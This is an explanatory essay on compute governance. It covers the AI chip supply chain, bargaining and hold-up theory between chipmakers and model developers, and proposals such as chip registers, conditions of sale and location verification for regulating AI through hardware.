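# Bargaining power between chipmakers and AI model developers, and what it means for regulating AI through computing power

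## Chipmakers, cloud operators and model developers, and what it means to regulate through compute

Compute governance is the use of computing power to make rules about artificial intelligence effective. Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The companies that train the most capable models use hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and only a few firms supply them. A government that can see where accelerators go, or decide who gets them, therefore has some control over who can build advanced AI. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and researchers have proposed using the same supply chain to enforce safety rules on model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

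Nvidia needs its largest customers almost as much as they need Nvidia, and a supplier that has to enforce rules on a customer risks losing the sale. Whether a rule works despite this commercial pressure depends on who the firms are and how easily each could do without the others.

### From lithography machine to trained model

The supply chain begins with the machines that print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines for it. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have never brought an EUV machine into use, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

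ASML's customers are chip manufacturers, above all TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, meaning that it makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from company filings and analysts' reports, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced fabrication at about 90%. Across all contract chipmaking, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share at 75%, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those were the two companies' own processors, and Counterpoint Research still regards Samsung's yield, the proportion of chips that come out working, as the obstacle to winning outside orders. Three firms can therefore make leading-edge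 chips, but TSMC is close to being the only one that makes them in volume for other companies.

To run a large model at useful speed, a processor needs high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it in the same package. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). After the processor is fabricated, TSMC joins it to the memory in a packaging process known as CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes that the processor leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and goes through packaging about eight weeks before.

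Epoch estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. Chips for phones and personal computers are made on the same fabrication lines. A rule on CoWoS packaging or high-bandwidth memory would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a rule on advanced fabrication in general would also affect many unrelated products.

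Chipmakers design and sell accelerators, usually without manufacturing them. Nvidia is the largest, but estimates of its share depend on what is counted. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) puts it at roughly 90% of the accelerator market. Epoch AI, which measures computing power rather than sales, puts it at just over 60% as of January 2026, with Google and Amazon holding most of the remainder. The gap probably comes from accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres and rarely sell on the open market. The lower figure is more useful to a regulator, because a rule that bound only Nvidia would not cover the other chips.

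Shipments of these custom chips are growing fast, and the chips have their own suppliers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates names Broadcom as Google's long-standing design partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's partners. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip by September.

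Most accelerators end up with a handful of very large owners, chiefly cloud operators that rent them out from their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta, unlike the other four, keeps most of its chips for its own use. Nvidia, in turn, appears to depend on a few large customers. Four or five of them have brought in about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Nvidia disclosures collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates.

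Among the model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while the AI laboratories of Google and Meta use what their parent companies own. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its own data centres in Memphis and in 2026 agreed to rent all of one of them to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together used less than half of the world's accelerators at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest probably ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, or models for images and biology. Epoch calls these figures tentative, and expects the two leading developers to take a growing share, because their compute has roughly quadrupled each year while the world's has tripled. If that continues, chipmakers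 will come to depend on how well those two developers do, even when a cloud operator buys the chips.

Some companies also span more than one layer. Google designs accelerators, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models. By Epoch AI's count, it held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, most of it on its own chips. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relationships among 25 companies in the chain, 300 pairs in all, and found that developers and cloud operators had mostly formed partnerships rather than merged. Aguirre argued that integration makes reporting rules harder to enforce, because less information about key inputs becomes public, but that an integrated company may be better able to meet strict security standards.

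### Why compute is attractive to regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework for regulating through this chain. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talented people, the other inputs to a model, because it has four properties.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, with cooling and power lines to match. Even the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues cite from 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts. Later evidence partly supports their claim. By September 2026, researchers with no legal powers had located 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it, so the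 operator has to report that.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Computing capacity that one user is using is also unavailable to others. By contrast, once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

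The third property is that compute is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their specifications compared. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specifications. The chip counts are also uncertain, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, because companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. A regulator with the power to demand sales records could remove much of the uncertainty in the counts.

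Finally, compute is produced by a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues stress that newcomers face high barriers and that supply is hard to expand quickly. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and none of the other inputs "high" on any, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also warn that the structure of the industry could change. That warning deserves more weight than they give it, because the number of suppliers could grow even though chips will always be physical objects that someone can count and lock up.

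What could a government do with these properties? The paper groups its proposals under three uses: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who has compute and roughly what they do with it. Cloud operators could report customers who run very large jobs, and an international registry could record every transfer of an advanced chip from the factory onwards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, whether by giving researchers time on public supercomputers, subsidising beneficial projects or slowing the whole field.

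Enforcement is the most ambitious use of compute in regulation and the least ready. One proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could combine a large number of them into a training cluster. Others would let an authority disable chips remotely, or require several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. The authors disagree about which of these are desirable and say that some need basic research first. They also list dangers, such as the loss of privacy and the concentration of power in whoever holds the controls, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

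Different mechanisms need the cooperation of different firms. A registry would start with foundries and chipmakers. Reports on customers have to come from cloud operators. Only the chipmaker can limit the connections between chips, because that is a design decision. "Regulating compute" therefore covers several policies aimed at different firms, and a firm that is the right target for one may be useless for another.

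Regulating through compute also works better for training than for use. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute at any stage. The authors accept both limits, and expect rules on deployment and other measures to cover what compute governance does not.

### Bargaining power and regulatory leverage

A firm in a concentrated market may have both bargaining power, the ability to get a larger share of the gains from a deal, and regulatory leverage, the ability to make another party obey a rule. The two are easy to confuse. Nvidia's gross margin, which the OECD puts at over 70%, is good evidence of bargaining power but hardly evidence of regulatory leverage, and may even be evidence against it.

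To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a batch of accelerators costs a chipmaker $6 billion to supply and is worth $10 billion more to a developer than its best alternative. The deal creates $4 billion of gains. At a price of $9 billion, the chipmaker keeps $3 billion and the developer $1 billion. Now a government asks the chipmaker to sell only to developers that follow a safety rule, which would cost this developer $2 billion. At the old price, the developer would do better to walk away, so the chipmaker must cut its price below $8 billion to keep the sale. The more the chipmaker charges, the less costly a rule it can impose without losing the customer, because the price and the cost of compliance both reduce the developer's gain.

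If every supplier has to attach the same condition, a developer cannot escape it by switching suppliers. Its only alternative is to do without new compute, and a company that depends on compute will accept a heavy burden to avoid that. A regulator should therefore care less about how profitable a supplier is than about how many suppliers there are and whether the rule binds all of them.

A supplier can have leverage without much bargaining power. A cloud operator on thin margins still has the chips in its own building and can cut off a customer within minutes. ASML, by contrast, is a monopolist but has no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. It could refuse to sell machines to a foundry, but any effect on a developer would arrive years later and also hit every other user of advanced chips. A rule that works through a supplier requires the government to get the supplier to comply, and the supplier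 to get the developer to comply. A chipmaker that earns half its data-centre revenue from four or five buyers has a strong incentive to lobby against such a duty or perform it half-heartedly, especially if past investments expose it to hold-up, in which buyers demand better terms once the money is sunk.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few firms control and that others can go around only slowly and at great expense. It is worth building a law on only if both conditions will last for years, long enough for a legislature to pass a rule and for the rule to bind several generations of models.

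Market share alone is a poor guide to regulating AI through compute. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 15% to 33% in the year to mid-2026, a large upheaval for SK hynix, but the same three companies still made nearly all of it, so a regulator would have had the same three companies to deal with. Developers can avoid Nvidia by using Google's or Amazon's chips, but those chips still depend on TSMC, which packages them on the same lines as Nvidia's. Cloud operators' collective share has been rising, but xAI has shown that a rich enough developer can build its own data centres.

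The question is whether the mutual dependence of chip suppliers and model developers can make AI safety rules enforceable, and which layer of the supply chain would remain a point of control the longest. Governments could regulate the chipmakers, of which Nvidia is by far the largest; the model developers directly; the cloud operators between them; or, further up the chain, the foundries and memory makers and their supplier ASML.

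## Bargaining between a supplier and a buyer who need each other

In most markets, competition sets the price, because a seller who asks too much loses customers to rivals and a buyer who offers too little gets nothing. In a bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer, neither side has competitors, so they set the price by bargaining. The accelerator market has more firms, but a chipmaker that depends on a few large customers is in a similar position, as is a developer whose software runs well on only one company's chips.

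Suppose a chip is worth 100 to a developer and costs a chipmaker 20 to make. If they fail to agree, the developer can use another supplier's chip for a gain of 30, and the chipmaker can sell to another customer at a profit of 10. These are their outside options. The developer will pay at most 70, because at any higher price the other chip is the better deal. The chipmaker will accept no less than 30, which covers its cost and the 10 it could earn elsewhere. Any price between 30 and 70 leaves both better off than no deal, but their costs and needs don't determine which price in that range they will agree on.

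Arthur Bowley, a British economist and statistician, published the classic article on bilateral monopoly in 1928. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists tended to agree for years afterwards that only "bargaining ability", a vague concept, could settle the outcome. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought in 1944 that the outcome depended on the players' psychology.

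In 1950, John Nash proposed that two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would have without an agreement. At a price *p*, the developer gains 70 − *p* over its outside option and the chipmaker gains *p* − 30. The product (70 − *p*)(*p* − 30) is largest when *p* is 50. The deal creates 80, which is 40 more than the two outside options are worth together, and the parties split that surplus equally. The developer ends up with 50 and the chipmaker with 30.

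On this theory, each side's alternatives affect the price even if nobody uses them. The price falls by half a unit for every unit the developer's outside option improves. If a second source (another supplier of the same or an interchangeable chip) raises the developer's outside option from 30 to 50, the price falls by 10, to 40.

### Hold-up

A developer may also destroy its own outside option by building around one kind of chip. Its engineers write and tune software for that chip, and it plans its racks, cooling and networks to suit it. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment, because it is worth much less if the trading partner changes. Suppose that after this work the other supplier's chip is worth nothing to the developer. The surplus over the outside options then grows from 40 to 70. Each side takes half, so the price rises from 50 to 65, even though the chip is no better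 than before.

A developer that foresees this may not build around the chip. Suppose the work costs 18 per chip. A developer that expects to pay 50 will end up with 32, slightly more than the 30 it could get elsewhere, so it goes ahead. If it expects to pay 65, it will end up with only 17, so it chooses the other supplier. The chipmaker then earns 10 from its other customer, and the two firms together give up a gain of 22.

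This is hold-up, with the seller instead of the buyer demanding better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the press and the cost of running it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day before the owner would do better to switch customers. The owner might also demand more than $5,500, perhaps by inventing a breakdown, because the publisher cannot easily find another press overnight.

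Neither party has to be a monopolist before they sign a contract. Oliver Williamson, whose work Klein and colleagues built on, wrote of "ex post small numbers opportunism", which can arise because a firm may have many possible partners before it signs a contract but very few afterwards. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, and Klein and colleagues suggest that this is because newspapers have to be printed without delay. Book publishers generally use other people's presses, because printing a book is less urgent and can be done anywhere in the country.

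A chipmaker takes little risk in making an accelerator that any cloud operator would buy, but far more in making a custom chip, because it may have nobody else to sell it to.

A chipmaker's power over developers that have already built around its product is temporary, because they can choose again when they plan their next data centre. For a regulator, that power is therefore weak evidence that the chipmaker would be a lasting chokepoint.

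### Contracts, ownership, shares and second sources

Agreeing on a price of 50 before the developer spends anything would solve this problem if the parties could foresee what will matter and a court would enforce the agreement quickly, but often neither is true. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s. Nearly three years later the lawsuits were still unresolved, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than they were owed under the contracts. Accelerators are probably harder to specify in advance than uranium, because the buyer cares about delivery dates, software support and the performance of chips that do not yet exist.

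The prospect of future business can make a firm keep a promise that courts cannot enforce. If the chipmaker raises its price from 50 to 65, it gains 15 on each chip of the current generation. If the developer responds by never buying from it again, the chipmaker loses 20 per chip on every later generation, because it earns 30 from this developer and could earn only 10 elsewhere. Raising the price is then not worthwhile unless the chipmaker cares little about the future. But Klein and colleagues point out that the arrangement fails if both sides know which deal will be the last, because a firm that cheats then has no future business to lose. A developer that is about to move to its own chip has little future business to offer, and so has little protection against a price increase.

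The best-known example of a long contract that failed is the one General Motors signed in 1919, agreeing to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The exclusive contract assured Fisher that it could safely invest in the specialised stamping machines needed to make the bodies. Because exclusivity also prevented General Motors from switching suppliers, the contract limited the price to cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other carmakers, and sent disputes to arbitration.

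Demand then shifted sharply to closed bodies, which made up over 65% of General Motors' production by 1924. Fisher was producing far more bodies for each dollar of capital, but the contract had no way to pass on the saving. Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines, where they would have been of little use to anyone else. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Klein revisited the case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), a decade after the original paper, and it became a standard textbook example. Ronald Coase and others later disputed that Fisher had held up General Motors at all.

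If one company owns both the supplier and the buyer, the price of a chip only moves money between its divisions. Klein and colleagues predicted that firms would choose ownership over contracts more often as the amount at risk from hold-up grew. But in Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 theory, the owner of an asset decides how to use it whenever the contract leaves the matter open, so a takeover protects the buyer's investments but weakens the incentives of the people who lose control. A developer that bought its chip designer would secure its supply, but the designers would have less reason to develop ideas whose value their new owner could take.

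Buying shares in a supplier without gaining control makes hold-up less profitable but does not prevent it. If the developer owned 60% of the chipmaker, its share of the profits would return 9 of the 15 it overpaid. General Motors bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, but according to Klein and colleagues the Fisher brothers kept complete control, and the conflict still occurred.

One remedy is for the supplier to invite a competitor. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in 1988 that a monopolist may gain by doing so if its customers have to invest before they can use the product. Suppose the chipmaker in the example licenses its design to a second manufacturer. The developer's software then runs on either company's chips, so the developer's outside option is still worth 50 after it invests, and the price is 40. The chipmaker earns 20. It would earn 45 from a developer locked in to its chips, but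 a developer that foresaw this would not have become a customer, and the chipmaker would have earned 10. The developer keeps 42 after paying for its software, so both firms gain.

Andrea Shepard argued in 1987 that a sole supplier cannot credibly promise to keep quality high once its customers have committed themselves, and that licensing a competitor makes the promise believable. The best-known example is IBM's demand that Intel license its processor to other manufacturers, including AMD. Each competitor licensed this way is another firm that a regulator's rule on suppliers has to cover.

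### Who bears the cost of a safety rule

In the original example, where the price is 50, a government might introduce a safety rule that costs 10 per chip. The rule could require audits of large training runs or location verification, which checks where an accelerator is after its sale. The deal would then create 70 instead of 80, and the surplus over the outside options would fall from 40 to 30. If the two sides split that surplus equally, the developer would get 45 and the chipmaker 25, so each would bear 5 of the cost.

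This is true whichever of them is legally required to pay. The price rises to 55 if the chipmaker pays and falls to 45 if the developer does. Economists have long made the same point about sales taxes, whose burden does not depend on whether the shop or the customer hands over the money.

This result holds only if the price can change and both firms' outside options stay the same. If a long contract fixes the price at 50, whichever firm has the duty bears the whole 10 until the contract ends, so the terms of current supply contracts matter in practice. The outside options may also change. A duty on one chipmaker does not affect the developer's alternative, but a duty on the developer may apply whatever chips it buys, which would reduce its outside option from 30 to 20. The price would then stay at 50 and the developer would bear the whole cost. This happens because the rule covers more transactions,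 and a rule on every chip supplier would weaken the developer's alternative in the same way.

Coverage matters even more when a rule is expensive. If the rule costs 45 per chip, the deal creates only 35, less than the 40 the two firms can get in total from their alternatives. The developer then buys from a supplier the rule does not cover, so the regulated chipmaker loses a customer and nobody is safer. If the rule also covers that supplier, the developer's alternative is worthless, because the cost of 45 exceeds the gain of 30. The chipmaker's other sale is still worth 10, but that is less than the 35 from the deal, so the trade goes ahead and the developer complies. The most a rule can cost without ending the trade is the gain from the deal before the rule's cost, minus the value of any alternatives the rule does not cover.

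The choice of which layer to regulate should therefore depend mainly on differences in coverage, information and enforcement, which remain when the price adjusts, and much less on who formally pays. A chipmaker knows how many accelerators it has sold and to whom, but it may know little about how they are used and, unlike a cloud operator, usually cannot cut off a customer after a sale. The developer knows what it is training, but has an obvious interest in how it describes the work.

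### When an outside option matters

The calculations so far assume that outside options always affect the price, but later work on bargaining casts doubt on that. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects Nash's solution to models in which the parties take turns making offers. Either impatience or the risk that talks will break down pushes them to agree, and the result approaches Nash's solution as these pressures become very small. But Nash's formula needs a figure for what each party has without an agreement, and in these models the value of walking away is often the wrong figure to use.

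Suppose bargaining hurts the two sides only by delaying the deal. If they are equally patient and can reply to each other quickly, they split the whole 80 equally, at a price of 60. If the developer threatens to leave for an option worth 30, the chipmaker can ignore the threat, because the developer would give up 40 by leaving. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that an outside option is irrelevant unless it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. If it is worth more, that party gets exactly what the option is worth and the other side gets the rest.

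The results are quite different from those of the simpler theory, as the following table shows.

| Situation | Price if the parties split the surplus over their outside options | Price if an outside option counts only when it beats the bargained share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's option worth 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Developer's option falls to 0 | 65 | 60 |
| Second source raises the option to 50 | 40 | 50 |
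| Rule costing 10, chipmaker pays | 55 | 65 |
| Rule costing 10, developer pays | 45 | 55 |
| Rule costing 45 on this chipmaker only | no sale | no sale |

Losing an option worth 30 now changes nothing, because the option had no effect anyway. Hold-up remains a problem, though, and a second source still solves it. If the firms bargained before the developer spent its 18, they would share a gain of 62 and settle on a price of 51. If they bargain afterwards, the price is 60, because the chipmaker no longer has to take the developer's spending into account. That would leave the developer with 22, so it would rather use the other supplier.

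Patience also affects the split. In the survey's basic model, if one side's losses from delay grow twice as fast as the other's, the more patient side gets two thirds of the gains. A developer racing its rivals to release a model may well be the less patient side. Its share of the 80 would then be about 27, which is less than its outside option of 30. The outside option now changes the outcome, so the developer gets 30 and pays 70.

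Experiments give some support to the newer theory, but whether it fits negotiations over accelerators depends heavily on the details of the procedure. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the theory predicted the deals people reached better than the conventional method did. The theory assumes that a party can walk out only after rejecting an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to keep it at the table. If a party can also walk out as soon as its own offer is rejected, its threat to leave is more effective. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested this difference and found the predicted effect, after allowing for a significant number of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

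There are also theoretical reasons to expect a result between the two columns. If the main pressure to agree is the risk that talks will collapse and leave both sides with their alternatives, the price in the example should be 50. In *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, Barth (1991) studied strikes in which the workers' income falls as the dispute goes on. The resulting wage is a weighted average of the standard solution and the workers' outside option, so the option affects the wage even when the workers would not take it. A developer whose old chips become less competitive each month is in a somewhat similar position. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options.

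The main conclusions about regulation do not depend on which theory is right. Under both theories, the two sides bear 5 each of a rule that costs 10, and any rule on this chipmaker alone that costs more than 40 ends the trade. The theories differ on some rules that cost between 10 and 40. Under the newer theory, once the cost reaches 20, the developer's share has fallen to the 30 it could get elsewhere, so the chipmaker bears any further increase. A chipmaker might therefore accept a cheap rule but fight an expensive one much harder than its customers would.

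### Two models of safety in AI supply chains

Two recent papers model bargaining and safety rules together, and they disagree about whether a weak rule can do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the developer of a general-purpose model bargains with a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then pays to make the model safer, and the specialist can add to its safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution, and in the simplest version revenue is proportional to the final level of safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either firm or both.

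A weak minimum safety level for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. Suppose the two firms have equal costs and share revenue equally. Without regulation, the paper's formulas give a final safety level of 0.5, with each firm contributing 0.25. If the specialist is required to reach at least 0.4, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist does only the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer's profit rises slightly, and the specialist loses most of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for every division of revenue that gives both firms a share, there is a weak minimum that has this effect.

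Rules on both firms can do much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without regulation. Each firm wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. The law makes such a promise credible, much as a second source does for a chipmaker's promise about prices. This result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety, because otherwise higher standards only add to the firms' costs.

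In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells access to its model to several firms competing for customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms also add their own safety measures. Accidents cost only the firms money, so the provider benefits from safety only because the firms will pay more for a safer model.

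Much as in hold-up, the provider may spend too little on safety because it pays the whole cost of its work before the fee is settled and then receives only part of the benefit. In one version of the model, the provider charges subscription fees and customers also invest. If bargaining gives the provider half the surplus, and the usefulness of its safety data to customers grows with the square root of the amount, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The customer firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, because a safer product takes business from competitors.

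In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or its customers, although a very strict one might drive firms out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler cost function and to the fact that they do not directly model competition and bargaining. The order of bargaining and investment probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues fix the division of revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts its safety spending leaves the specialist to pay for safety. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, and a less safe model earns a lower fee.

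Tsoy's results on liability match the worked example closely. If the law moves part of an existing liability from the customer firms to the provider, investment and profits stay the same and only the fee rises. But adding new liability encourages investment in safety if the investment can prevent most of the accidents, and also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. Competition among providers lowers fees and leaves safety investment unchanged.

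Both models concern developers and their customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models the same relationship but examines consumer surplus instead of safety. Applying the two models to chipmakers and developers is an inference, and only parts of them carry over well. The result on liability should carry over, because it depends on little more than a price that can adjust. The disagreement about weak rules is a reason to be cautious about regulating developers alone, but a chipmaker does not make a model safer in the way a developer does, so it has less safety effort to cut back.

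Both papers also assume that firms cannot evade the rules, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for regulating through compute. The papers are perhaps most useful for thinking about safety features in the chips themselves. In both models, a supplier invests in safety because someone downstream will pay for it. A developer gains little from a chip that reports its location to a government and would probably pay nothing extra for one. By that reasoning, chipmakers will not supply many chips with such features unless the law or a large customer requires them.

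## The case for regulating chipmakers

Some researchers want the law to require safety features in chips, and most of them see this as part of a larger plan to regulate AI mainly through chipmakers.

### One rule at the point of sale

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes making access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A government would stop any developer that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips to train a frontier model. Internationally, members of a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country without certified oversight of its AI industry.

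Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, oversees goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield and co-authors also estimate that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than 1 in 100 high-end chips, so regulating them would leave most of the electronics industry unaffected.

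A rule on chip sales also covers new AI developers. A regulator of developers has to identify them first, and new ones may appear after the law takes effect. A rule on sales applies to a new company when it places its first large order, before it has trained a model. It applies to existing companies repeatedly, because their chips go out of date within a few years and they have to buy more, so the seller nearly always has a future sale it can withhold.

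The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more commercial argument. Export bans reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage smuggling. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that if chips could check their own licences, the United States could sell to more countries and restrict only particular users or uses. CNAS would also reward chipmakers for the development work. For example, the government might promise not to extend export controls to new countries if firms built in a specified set of security features. Such rewards could plausibly solve the problem that no customer will pay for these features, at least for Nvidia and AMD. Google would gain much less from export markets because it keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres.

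The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, has the most ambitious plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and they see control of chips as a key means of doing so. They warn that this control could fail because better algorithms may reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, some chips are untracked, and other countries may learn to make their own. Belfield similarly accepts that the case for regulating chipmakers is much weaker if frontier models stop needing ever more compute.

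### Registers, large buyers and conditions of sale

The simplest duty would be to keep a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity, and sellers would report every transfer until the chip was scrapped. Belfield suggested in 2024 that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. That list already looks short because it omits AMD and Broadcom, although TSMC's reports would reveal most of what those two produce.

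Ansari (2026) rated the maturity of 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that a register needs engineering work but no new science. In the United States, a register is still only a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists it among the measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could set up.

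A register records what sellers report, so it may not show where the chips are. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that supply small resellers around the world. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real servers were gone.

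Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips, perhaps to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study), so removing a few more would be a small burden. If a tenth of a customer's chips had gone missing, a request for 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, though the embassy would still have to recognise any fake sent in its place.

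A chipmaker could also check who actually owns each customer and report those whose purchases pass some threshold. Exporters already check their customers to some extent, and foundries must send the Bureau quarterly reports on some of the chip designers they supply. But a smuggler can split an order among several front companies, and even an accurate report would identify the buyer of the chips, who may not be the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so Nvidia's reports would mostly list cloud operators.

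Conditions of sale would go further by requiring customers to promise to follow a safety standard and to demand the same promise from anyone they resell to. These conditions need no new technology, but a contract binds only the parties that sign it. In a 2017 case about printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company cannot use its patents to control a product it has already sold. Avellar and Grunewald explain that export law, by contrast, also makes foreign resellers liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". A rule at the point of sale therefore reaches every later user only if a statute extends it to them or the chip enforces it.

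Nvidia tried a condition of this kind in 2017, when it changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards to forbid using the cards in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The change protected sales of its much more expensive data-centre cards. The clause stayed in the licence, but smaller cloud companies kept renting out GeForce cards by the hour.

### How to check where a chip is

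Location verification is the most developed proposal for checking a chip after it is sold. A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the maximum distance in kilometres is

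*D* = 200 × *T*.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a chip in Tokyo exchanging signals with a server in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. China is farther away than that, so the owner has shown that the chip is not there.

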